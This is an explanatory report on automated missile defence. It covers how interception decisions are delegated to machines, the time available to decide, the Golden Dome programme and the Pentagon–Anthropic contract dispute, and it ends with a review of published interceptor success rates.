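# Automated missile defence: accuracy, reliability and the delegation of interception decisions to machines

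## What does an automated missile defence do, and which decisions can it take?

A missile defence system detects and destroys attacking missiles before they reach their targets. It consists of sensors (mostly radars), computers that turn the sensors' signals into a picture of the sky, and interceptors, which are missiles or other weapons fired to destroy an incoming missile, aircraft or drone. Many systems also defend against aircraft, and missile defence and air defence share most of their equipment and vocabulary. At least 89 armed forces operate air defences that can identify, track and intercept airborne threats, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

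Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes an early example in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). SAGE, a continental air defence network, combined reports from many radars and showed its operators which defences could reach each aircraft. The operators then gave the order to engage. By the 1980s the US Army had Patriot and the US Navy had Aegis, and both could detect a target and fire at it without a human order for the individual shot. People have disagreed ever since about whether crews should let them do so, and against which targets.

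### The engagement sequence

Suppose an enemy launches a short-range ballistic missile at an airfield defended by a Patriot battery, which has a radar, a control van and several launchers. The steps from detecting the missile to intercepting it form the engagement sequence, which soldiers also call the kill chain.

The radar must first detect the missile. It sends out pulses, and software separates the echoes of real objects from noise, weather and ground clutter. People take no part during detection, but they choose beforehand where the radar should concentrate its search. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a US Navy commander's study of Aegis and Patriot, points out that turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can make a ship's radar register false contacts or miss real ones.

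Software then links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. If the object is coasting, the computer can also estimate where it will come down.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, altitude and path with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft. For aircraft, it also uses IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft. A Patriot crew can leave identification to the computer or do it by hand, and this setting is separate from the one that governs firing. People can also use information the radar cannot provide, such as a flight plan or a warning from another unit.

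If the track counts as hostile, software works out which launcher can reach it and when, and ranks it against other threats. A ship with several kinds of missile can either fire a long-range interceptor early or wait and use a shorter-range one.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist whose work with the system goes back more than 35 years.

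After launch, the battery guides the interceptor towards the target. The newest type, PAC-3, switches on its own seeker for the final approach and destroys the target by colliding with it. Nobody steers the interceptor, but an operator can still abort its flight. If radar data show that the target is still coming and time remains, the battery can fire again.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

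A ballistic missile runs its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts. The boost phase lasts while the engines burn, which is a few minutes for an intercontinental missile. Infrared satellites can detect the bright exhaust, and the missile has not yet released its warheads or any decoys, so the defender has one large, conspicuous target. However, an interceptor must start close to the launch site to reach the missile in time. None of the five systems described below works in this phase. Golden Dome, the layered homeland defence that the US government ordered in January 2025, is planned to include interceptors in orbit, partly to hit missiles during the boost phase.

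In the midcourse phase the warhead coasts through space. For an intercontinental missile this is the longest part of the flight, about twenty minutes, which may leave time for more than one shot. But there is no air to slow objects down, so a light decoy balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The central problem here is telling the real warhead from decoys and debris, which engineers call discrimination. The US ground-based midcourse system works in this phase, as do Aegis ships with suitable interceptors and Israel's Arrow 3.

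The terminal phase begins when the warhead falls back into the atmosphere. Drag strips away light decoys, but a long-range warhead is then about a minute or less from impact, and a battery can protect only the area around it. Patriot and Israel's Arrow 2 intercept missiles in this phase. Cruise missiles and drones fly under power through the air for their whole flight, so the three phases do not apply to them. Short-range rockets and artillery shells follow ballistic paths, but their flights are so brief that defenders usually treat them as a separate problem.

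### Five systems in service

Patriot, which the US Army fielded in the 1980s, is a mobile ground system against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US defence of the 1970s against nuclear missiles. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use this mode, but it changed that position after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

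Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and several allied navies use it too. Its main radar can follow more than 100 targets at once while also searching and guiding missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A crew can require human permission for each launch or let the system engage targets under supervision. A keyed switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the missile launchers.

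Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that gives a ship a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It has manual and automatic modes. In automatic mode, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), the search radar picks up a threat at about 10 miles, the fire-control radar locks on at 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. It keeps firing until the threat is gone, then turns to the next one or stops.

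Iron Dome, in Israeli service since 2011, intercepts rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It predicts where each one will land and saves its interceptors for those heading towards people or important sites. Public accounts conflict on how autonomous it is. Watts and Bode found reports of both manual and automatic modes, a US defence department article that describes a person in the loop, and analysts who call the system fully autonomous in choosing and attacking targets.

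The US ground-based midcourse system defends the country against a limited attack by intercontinental missiles. Its interceptors are in silos in Alaska and California, and each carries a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into a warhead in space. Army crews operate the fire-control system. Much less is publicly known about its operating modes than about Patriot's, so it is hard to tell how much of the planning before a launch happens without the crews.

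### Who decides, and when

Three common phrases describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each shot before the system fires. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. Work's example of this last type, from outside missile defence, is CAPTOR, a US mine of 1979 that lay on the deep sea floor, listened for submarines and released a torpedo with no further human decision.

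US policy classifies these weapons slightly differently. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A Patriot in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even while a crew is watching it, an arrangement the policy calls "operator-supervised".

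These categories are useful, but they describe only the last moment before firing, and Aegis shows how much a crew may have settled by then. Before a deployment, Montgomery explains, its operators write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules for sorting tracks. The conditions cover:

- position, including range, bearing and altitude;
- motion, including course, speed and whether the object is approaching;
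- identity and IFF response;
- category, meaning air, surface or subsurface.

A simplified rule might be to treat an air track as hostile and prepare to engage it if it is approaching above a certain speed, is within a certain range, and gives no friendly IFF reply. The crew is supposed to revise the rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

The person who writes such a rule has therefore already made part of the decision to fire, perhaps weeks before the missile appears. If an officer must press a button to fire, the officer sees only what the rule has let through to the screen. If the system may fire by itself, the rule determines whether it fires unless someone objects. In both cases, a badly chosen speed or range introduces an error before anyone can press the button or object. Operators are also not always sure what they have written. Montgomery's interviews with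 Aegis personnel found distrust of the system, which she attributes partly to a poor understanding of how the rules interact.

Patriot crews have less to adjust. Hawley calls the system's automatic feature mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic. In the 2003 Iraq war, after a friendly-fire shootdown, commanders improvised such a point by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to review an engagement first. It also meant that the order "bring your launchers to ready", which sounds like a preparation, was in effect an order to shoot.

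Published accounts differ somewhat on how Aegis crews use their freedom. Montgomery describes a deliberate human break before engagement as the Navy's normal practice. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said in The War Zone's interview *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start, and that how far it does so depends on how much its users trust it. He expected them to rely increasingly on "command by negation", in which the operator steps in only to veto. The two accounts are compatible if he was describing what the machine can do and what fast attacks require, and she was describing what the Navy ordinarily permits. The same ship may delegate very different amounts to the same software on a peacetime patrol and under attack.

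### Written rules and learned classifiers

None of this requires machine learning. With a fixed rule, a programmer or operator writes down the condition, such as a speed, altitude, heading or predicted point of impact. With a machine-learned classifier, engineers supply many labelled examples, such as radar recordings of missiles and aircraft, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the boundary between "missile" and "aircraft", and it can be hard to work out afterwards why the program classified a particular object as one or the other.

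An inspector can test a rule by reading it and trying values just above and below its limit, although a large set of interacting rules may still behave unexpectedly. A learned classifier may be better at handling patterns that no one thought to write rules for, but its behaviour on objects unlike its training examples is harder to predict.

Public sources suggest that the fielded systems mostly follow written rules. Aegis, for example, has doctrine statements. According to Montgomery, Patriot's computer assesses speed, altitude and, for aircraft, the transponder signal. More generally, Work explains that US autonomous weapons have compared possible targets with a library of approved ones and held fire when nothing matched. He treats newer AI functions as the next step.

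A missile defence system described as "AI" does not necessarily use machine learning. The US defence department article on Iron Dome, which Watts and Bode quote, credits the system with an "artificial intelligence function" that determines whether incoming rounds endanger people or facilities. A trajectory calculation and a map would be enough for that. They also cite Russian media reports of an AI upgrade to Pantsir, a short-range air defence system, that picks the best tactic against an attack. Neither description establishes that the software learned from data. Montgomery classes both Aegis and Patriot, including their if-then rules, as "narrow AI". Learned components cannot be ruled out in some of these systems because much of their software is secret, especially the discrimination software of the ground-based midcourse system.

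### Leaks and false engagements

Any method of sorting tracks can fail in two ways. It can allow a leak, which is an attacking missile or warhead that gets through the defence, or it can cause a false engagement, which is a shot at something that should not have been shot at, such as a civilian airliner or a friendly aircraft. A false engagement of one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire. Leaks also happen when an interceptor misses, but the leaks that matter here begin with a decision not to shoot.

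Every system needs a threshold of evidence for firing, such as a minimum speed, a number of consistent radar returns, or a probability that the tracked object is hostile. A stricter threshold prevents more false engagements, because fewer harmless objects meet it. It also lets more real missiles through, because some look ambiguous on radar and no longer meet it.

The mix of traffic makes the trade harsher. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, according to a Defense Science Board review that Montgomery cites, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Imagine that a system misjudged just one sortie in 10,000 as an attack and fired each time. It would shoot at about four friendly aircraft, nearly half as many as there were missiles. A tenfold stricter rule would bring the expected number below one, but if the same rule also rejected one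 real missile in nine, one would get through unopposed. (The error rates are invented, and many of those sorties never came near a Patriot.)

The right threshold for firing depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real attacker, *L* the harm if an attacker gets through, and *F* the harm of a false engagement. If every shot hits, and leaving aside the price of the interceptor, the expected harm is *pL* from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* from firing. Firing is then less harmful whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half. If letting an attacker through is 99 times as harmful as a false engagement, as a defender might judge for a nuclear warhead, the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

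This helps to explain why an engagement logic that suited Safeguard did not suit Patriot. Safeguard was built for nuclear war, where Hawley says "risk tolerance is very high", and it operated at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air that it often shares with friendly aircraft. Refusing to shoot does not solve this problem. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and expressly states that this does not mean never engaging.

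Israeli commanders have openly made the opposite choice. Watts and Bode record that after an Iron Dome battery launched interceptors in response to machine-gun fire from Gaza in March 2018, the head of Israel's air defences blamed "over-sensitivity" in the system but defended the underlying policy, saying that maximum defence "carries a price". Wasting an interceptor on bullets does little harm, but the same setting would be much harder to justify in airspace full of airliners. To reduce both false engagements and missed threats, a defender needs better information, such as a second radar, a reliable IFF reply or a few more seconds of tracking.

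## How much time is there to decide, and does speed require automation?

The time a crew has to track an incoming object before having to fire depends on the object's speed, how early a sensor detects it, and how long an interceptor takes to reach it. The object's flight time can range from under a minute to about half an hour, so the common argument that missiles are too fast for people holds only for some attacks.

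The table below uses round figures. Half an hour is the usual estimate for an intercontinental missile. The other entries follow from the distances, heights and speeds shown, and the times for real weapons can differ widely from them.

| Attack | Assumed flight | Launch to impact | Time left once a sensor has found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 10,000 km | about 30 minutes | about 29 minutes, but only 2 to 4 of the 3 to 5 minutes of boost |
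| Submarine-launched ballistic missile on a low trajectory | 2,000 km at an average of 5 km/s | about 7 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider of regional range | 2,000 km at 2 km/s, 40 km up | about 17 minutes | about 16 minutes if satellites can follow it, about 7 with a ground radar alone |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile | 5 m above the water, at 300 m/s or 1 km/s | depends on launch distance | about 90 or 30 seconds, from a ship's radar 20 m up |
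| Short-range rocket | 10 to 40 km | 45 to 90 seconds | a few seconds less |

The Earth's curvature explains the last column for gliders and sea-skimmers. A radar cannot detect targets below its horizon, and the distance in kilometres at which it first detects a target is roughly 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For the ship and the sea-skimmer, this is about 28 km. A ballistic warhead climbs hundreds of kilometres into space, so it comes over the horizon much sooner. A glider flies low for most of its route, so it stays hidden from ground radars for longer even though it may be slower than the warhead.

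### One interception from orbit, step by step

These are times to impact, and a crew can use only part of them. The case with the least time in current US plans is an orbiting interceptor that must hit an intercontinental missile while the missile's engines are still burning.

Suppose the engines burn for 240 seconds.

1. An infrared satellite needs perhaps 30 seconds to see the exhaust, because the missile may first have to climb above cloud. That leaves 210 seconds.
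2. Software needs perhaps another 30 seconds of observations to work out where the missile is heading. That leaves 180.
3. The nearest interceptor is 500 km away and flies at 5 km/s, so it needs 100 seconds to arrive. That leaves 80.

In those 80 seconds, somebody must establish that the launch is an attack and not a test or a satellite launch, and give the order. The time left depends heavily on the assumed length of the burn. It is 140 seconds for a 300-second burn and only 20 seconds for a 180-second burn.

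Giving people more time to decide also requires more interceptors. If the system fires the moment it has a track, its interceptors can reach missiles up to 900 km away (180 seconds at 5 km/s). If it waits 80 seconds for a person, they can reach only 500 km. Each interceptor then covers less than a third of the area, so the defender needs roughly three times as many in orbit. A 30-second wait would require about 40% more. These estimates leave out the interceptor's height above the target and the time it needs to get up to speed, both of which make the problem harder. Even with no wait, the defender needs many interceptors, because each one soon moves out of range and another must take over. An interceptor in low orbit stays within range of a given place for only seven to ten minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform,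 AI*.

The timeline for the same missile is quite different for the ground-based midcourse system. Suppose its interceptor needs 10 minutes to reach the missile and must hit it by minute 25, so it has to leave its silo by minute 15. If satellites and radars take until minute 8 to produce a good enough track, people have about 7 minutes to decide. If a commander wants to see whether the first shot hit before firing a second, the wait comes out of the same 7 minutes.

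### The case for automation

US officials mostly base their arguments on the short end of this range. In an April 2026 release by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, Major General Mark Piper of the North American air defence command said the country had to move beyond systems "operating at human speed" and "make decisions in milliseconds". Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, goes further and holds that hypersonic salvos and massed attacks require command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

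The best-known version comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of research and AI. On a podcast in March 2026, he asked listeners to imagine that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to shoot at, he said, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He thought an autonomous response carried little risk because it would take place in space, against a missile already on its way to attack. He also described a laser that automatically shoots down drones approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked who could object to that.

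Contractors make a related argument about the number of missiles. In August 2025, the Pentagon briefed industry on Golden Dome in Huntsville, Alabama, with slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (Defense One, 2025) cites a participant who said that planners used to think about a dozen or so missiles from North Korea or Iran, and now had to think about dozens or hundreds from Russia or China. At a public conference in the same city, Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, proposed moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop' for fire control". Software would recommend which interceptors to use, and the crew could shrink from a dozen people to "two men in a can".

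Wald's employer has since become one of the companies developing interceptors for orbit, so it has an interest in the answer. His argument is also partly about staffing, as is that of Marcia Holmes, a deputy director of Golden Dome, who told a Miami conference that more autonomy would reduce crews and therefore running costs. That may be a good reason to automate, but it doesn't depend on how quickly a missile arrives.

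### Which attacks really leave no time

Michael's 90 seconds makes sense as the time available to one layer of the defence. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had interceptors in orbit in mind, and that nobody could station people in space to see, target and shoot within 90 seconds. The figure is close to the 80 seconds left in the example above. It cannot be the whole flight time of a missile from China. At five times the speed of sound, the speed he mentions elsewhere, a missile covers only about 150 km in 90 seconds and would take almost two hours to travel 10,000 km. A glider flying four times as fast would still need nearly half an hour.

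For that layer, the speed argument is strong. One officer could conceivably approve one shot in 80 seconds, but if 100 missiles rise together, the officer has less than a second for each. The argument is similarly strong for the short-range rocket and the supersonic sea-skimmer. Of the ship's 28 seconds, tracking and classification take 15 and the interceptor's flight takes 6. The missile must also be hit at least 5 km out, which rules out its last few seconds of flight and leaves about 2 seconds to decide. Against the slower sea-skimmer, the same calculation leaves more than 50 seconds, which is enough for a trained officer to approve a shot but not to telephone anybody.

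Intercepting an intercontinental missile in midcourse leaves minutes to decide. Intercepting a regional glider may too, if satellites track it. Against a submarine-launched missile, a battery near the target has only seconds to fire once the missile comes within range, but the crew may have had five or six minutes' warning. Commanders can use those minutes to decide whether to let the battery fire, even if nobody has time to approve each shot.

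Michael's remark about an operator's eyes also conflates identification with firing. Computers already do the identifying, and if they do it faster, the person who approves the shot has more time. In the orbital example, software that computed the missile's course in 10 seconds instead of 30 would leave 20 more seconds for a decision, or let the defender need fewer interceptors.

Sensors can add far more than that. If an aircraft at 9,000 metres carries the radar, the horizon for a sea-skimmer moves out from 28 km to about 400 km, and the warning time for the slower missile rises from 90 seconds to about 22 minutes. The ship still needs an interceptor that can fly beyond its own horizon and take guidance from the aircraft. Satellites could play the same role against gliders, but they would have to follow a fairly dim object after its booster burns out. The Space Development Agency, which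 buys satellites for the US military, intends to start deploying a network with global coverage in 2029. Government auditors think the agency has underestimated the risks of delay and cost overrun, according to Breaking Defense.

Additional sensors would help little in the boost phase, because satellites already detect the missile within its first minute. The remaining option there is to grant authority in advance, when there is plenty of time to decide. During a crisis, a commander might rule that for the next six hours the system may engage anything rising from certain launch fields if at least ten objects rise within two minutes. An officer could also approve the defence against a whole raid with a single order and leave software to pair interceptors with missiles. In both cases a person judges whether there is an attack, or defines what would count as one, and the machine does the part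 that no person could do quickly enough.

The quality of the advance rule then matters a great deal. Michael's assurance that the system would only be hitting something that was "trying to get you" holds only if the system has classified the object correctly. In its first minutes a satellite launcher can look much like a missile, and an interceptor that destroyed one would have attacked another country's rocket during a peaceful launch. The harm *F* of a false engagement, in the threshold *F*/(*F* + *L*), is therefore larger here than "because it's in space" suggests. A missed shot in the boost phase is also less final than one in the terminal phase, because the midcourse and terminal defences may still stop the missile. By then they may face several warheads and many decoys, so waiting can make interception harder.

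Decisions can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the attacker's speed. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) recall that drones flew over Langley-Eustis, a base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Staff detected the drones but could not tell their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to act, so a faster computer would not have helped.

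### Golden Dome's dial, and what the 2026 tests showed

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said he wants operators to choose the degree of automation. In August 2026 he said the command software must combine and interpret data from military, commercial and some allied sensors, pick the best weapon for each threat, carry out the engagement and assess the damage. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* quotes him as saying this needs "a bunch of artificial intelligence", and that crews will be able to set the automation anywhere "from none to fully automated". On 14 September he added that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerated.

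This is a sensible answer to the range of times in the table, and Patriot and Aegis crews have had cruder versions of it for decades. Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no chain of command can handle thousands of tracks in a hypersonic attack, but they object that Guetlein has described a slider without specifying who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and, if so, which engagements the system should refuse. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules written and rehearsed before the first interceptor goes into orbit. So far they have found no contract for the rule that connects sensor to shooter, a model to rehearse it, or a test to prove it.

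Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, whose sirens sound within seconds of a radar detection with no person in the chain. The comparison holds for writing rules early and practising them against thousands of real launches. It holds less well for the stakes, because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false engagement destroys something. Israel also gets its practice from frequent rocket fire, and nobody can practise against thousands of real intercontinental attacks.

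Nine companies are quickly developing the software under separate contracts with the Golden Dome office. They demonstrate their progress to Guetlein every Thursday night and can vote out a partner that does not do its share, according to his remarks published by AFCEA, a military communications association. His office has also set up ApexR, a data system that uses AI to interpret sensor data.

The program has held two large tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the "first milestone test" in June 2026. According to his statement, quoted by The Debrief (2026), a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming threats using directed energy (lasers or microwaves). The targets were drones and cruise missiles. The Pentagon released few technical details, and Hegseth did not say how many targets there were, how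 fast they flew, or whether a person approved the engagements or could have stopped them. He also praised the "elite warfighters" he saw working with the technology, so people evidently had some role in the test.

He was probably describing an event at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* reports that the military fired several laser and microwave weapons there for him that same week, with lasers of 20 to 300 kilowatts. Guetlein later named White Sands as the site of one of the two tests. If he was describing that event, "autonomously" refers to short-range weapons on a test range. Automating such a defence against drone swarms is useful, but it is the easier part of the problem, because a commander can clear the airspace beforehand and a mistaken laser shot over a desert range does limited harm.

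Later statements put more emphasis on the software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said in August that the tests were meant to "validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons, over the greatest distances the military had yet tried. He promised larger tests within a year, but Easley (2026) points out in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* that these depend on funding that Congress had not approved. In a speech that month, Guetlein called one of the events the most complex integrated missile defence test in the country's history and said that the White Sands test was "a fraction" of what the program must do by 2028 (*Guetlein*, Aerospace America).

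The orbital interceptors are further behind. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August, and some of these tests involved sending data from sensors to interceptors. Flight tests will begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The stage due in 2028 will mainly connect existing systems, and newer technologies are to follow by 2035. The orbital interceptors, for which the argument that speed requires automation is strongest, have therefore not yet flown, while the midcourse system already in service leaves people several minutes to decide.

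### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 90-second scenario became public through a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The agreement ruled out using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work that August and began to renegotiate, asking for permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

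Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help stop a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December and says it concerned hypersonic missiles. It cites people familiar with the administration as saying that Amodei suggested checking with Anthropic during the attack. A Washington Post report, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, places the meeting in January and says the weapon was an intercontinental missile. In that report, a defence official summarises the reply as an offer to take a call and work it out. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had said "maybe that's an exception, but just call me every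 time", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defence "and similar uses". Sources close to the company said it had offered a specific exception for missile defence. On 24 February 2026, Amodei repeated to Hegseth that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

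No recording or transcript has settled what Amodei said. The reports that he wanted a phone call all come from the government's side, and the only named witness they quote is Michael. The two sides are closer on the exception than the quarrel suggests. In the podcast, Michael recalled Anthropic answering his missile scenario with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and then offering another for drone swarms. He objected that he could not foresee every use over the next 20 years and did not want to negotiate them one at a time. Anthropic held that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that its restrictions were narrow.

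Calling a supplier for permission during an attack would be absurd with 80 seconds to decide, and reckless with 7 minutes. A written exception grants permission in advance, so no call is needed. If Anthropic offered one, the speed of missiles was no reason to reject it, and the remaining disagreement was about who should set the limits on uses that neither side had yet thought of.

The talks failed. By early March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut it off from defence work. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving the military six months to phase it out. Anthropic said it would sue. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

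It is also unclear what Claude would have done in missile defence. Michael mentioned telling decoys from warheads and choosing a weapon for a given trajectory, but existing systems do this with specialised software. A general-purpose language model might be more useful for planning, or for summarising intelligence before an attack. None of the accounts of the dispute mentions testing Claude on radar or infrared data, or measuring how quickly it could answer.

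## How often have missile defences hit their targets?

Published success rates for missile defences range from under 10% to 100%, sometimes for the same battle. People disagree about what to count and about facts that are hard to observe, such as whether an interceptor destroyed a warhead or only burst near it.

### One salvo, several success rates

In a hypothetical attack, an enemy launches 100 ballistic missiles at a country. Ten fail on the way. The defenders' software predicts that 40 of the rest will come down in the desert or the sea, so the batteries do not fire at those. That leaves 50 threatening missiles. The batteries fire two interceptors at each of 45 missiles and cannot reach the other five. They destroy 36 of the 45. The nine they missed and the five they could not reach all hit something of value.

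| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kills per missile launched | 36 of 100 | 36% |
| Kills per interceptor fired | 36 of 90 | 40% |
| Kills per missile judged threatening | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| Kills per missile engaged | 36 of 45 | 80% |
| Missiles launched that hit nothing of value | 86 of 100 | 86% |

Suppose the attacker had also sent 100 slow drones, and fighter aircraft had shot down every one. A spokesman could then announce that 186 of 200 weapons, or 93%, had failed to get through. All these figures are correct, but residents care most about the 14 hits, while an officer deciding how many interceptors to buy needs to know how many it takes to destroy a missile.

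The 40% per interceptor understates the single-shot kill probability, which is the chance that one interceptor destroys the target it is fired at. If that chance is *p* and the two shots succeed or fail independently, the pair destroys the target with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². This equals 80% when *p* is about 55%. The 40% is lower because the first interceptor often destroys the missile and leaves the second with nothing to hit.

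Hit rates also depend on what counts as a kill. An interceptor can break up a missile's body but leave the warhead to fall and explode, or it can destroy a missile that has already released its bomblets.

### The midcourse system's flight tests

Nobody has fired the US ground-based midcourse system in combat, so its record consists entirely of tests. A Department of Defense (2018) summary listed 10 intercepts in 18 attempts since 1999. By 2021 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, was listing 12 in 19.

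The change comes from a single test in March 2019, which added one attempt and two hits to the agency's totals. Wasserbly reports in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* that the agency launched a mock intercontinental missile from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and fired two interceptors at it from California, about 50 seconds apart. The first interceptor destroyed the mock warhead, and the second hit one of the remaining objects.

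The most recent intercept was in December 2023, when soldiers hit an intermediate-range missile with an upgraded interceptor (U.S. Army, *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*). By the agency's method, that makes 13 successes in 20 tests, or 65%. If the salvo counts as one success rather than two, the total is 12 in 20, or 60%. Some sources give 12 in 21, or 57%, which may also count a 2007 test in which the target failed and no interceptor was launched.

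The contractor Northrop Grumman called the 2023 test the last one planned for the program. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), lists only a simulated intercept for the system in the year to September 2025. In that exercise, a new radar in Alaska tracked a real target, and the fire-control system planned an engagement but launched no interceptor.

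Some of the early failures were caused by faults in the interceptor, not by difficulty telling warheads from decoys. In one test the cooling of the kill vehicle's infrared sensor malfunctioned, and in another the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster.

The Missile Defense Agency also publishes a combined figure for tests of its own programs and Patriot. In 2021 it stood at 92 hits in 112 attempts, or 82%. Most of those tests involved shorter-range systems, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the United States could stop an intercontinental missile.

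The test conditions make even 65% hard to interpret. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, call the tests "highly scripted" and note that all the intercepts happened under conditions that favoured the defence. The testers choose the target, its path and the period in which it will fly. DOT&E likewise finds that the agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, which makes the test less realistic. The agency's tests have included few kinds of countermeasures and few large raids, and adversaries have been developing missiles faster than the agency develops targets to imitate them.

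A developer has good reason to start with easy tests, because if a new kill vehicle cannot hit a plain target in good conditions, a harder test would waste an interceptor that costs about $70 million. But the harder tests have mostly not followed. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, quotes a warning from government auditors that a decade of fewer tests than planned had left less data to "demonstrate and validate capabilities". DOT&E still says the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

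### Patriot against Scuds in 1991

On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a plant owned by Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had engaged 42 Iraqi Scuds and intercepted 41. An Army general later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. After the war, the Army claimed success in about 80% of engagements over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel. In 1992 it lowered these figures to about 70% and 40%.

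Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the evidence in September 1992 and found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Strong evidence could be a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in its fuse section, or radar data showing debris in the air just after a Patriot exploded. The Army had said it was highly confident that Patriots had destroyed warheads in about 25% of engagements, but in many of those cases the data showed only that the Patriot had come close.

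The 9% is the share of engagements in which the Army had strong evidence that Patriot succeeded. Critics sometimes mistakenly quote it as Patriot's success rate. In most other engagements, nobody had recorded enough data to tell whether Patriot succeeded, and investigators sometimes reached the craters days or weeks after the impact.

George Lewis and Theodore Postol, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of the engagements and found almost no destroyed warheads. Patriot's defenders replied that a television camera takes about 30 frames a second, and that the missiles travel tens of metres between frames. That is a fair objection to reading any single clip, but it doesn't support the Army's higher numbers. The Scuds tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so a Patriot could home in on a piece of the body while the warhead fell separately.

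These rates are per engagement, so they leave out Scuds that no battery engaged, such as the one that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran.

### Iron Dome and the contrail argument

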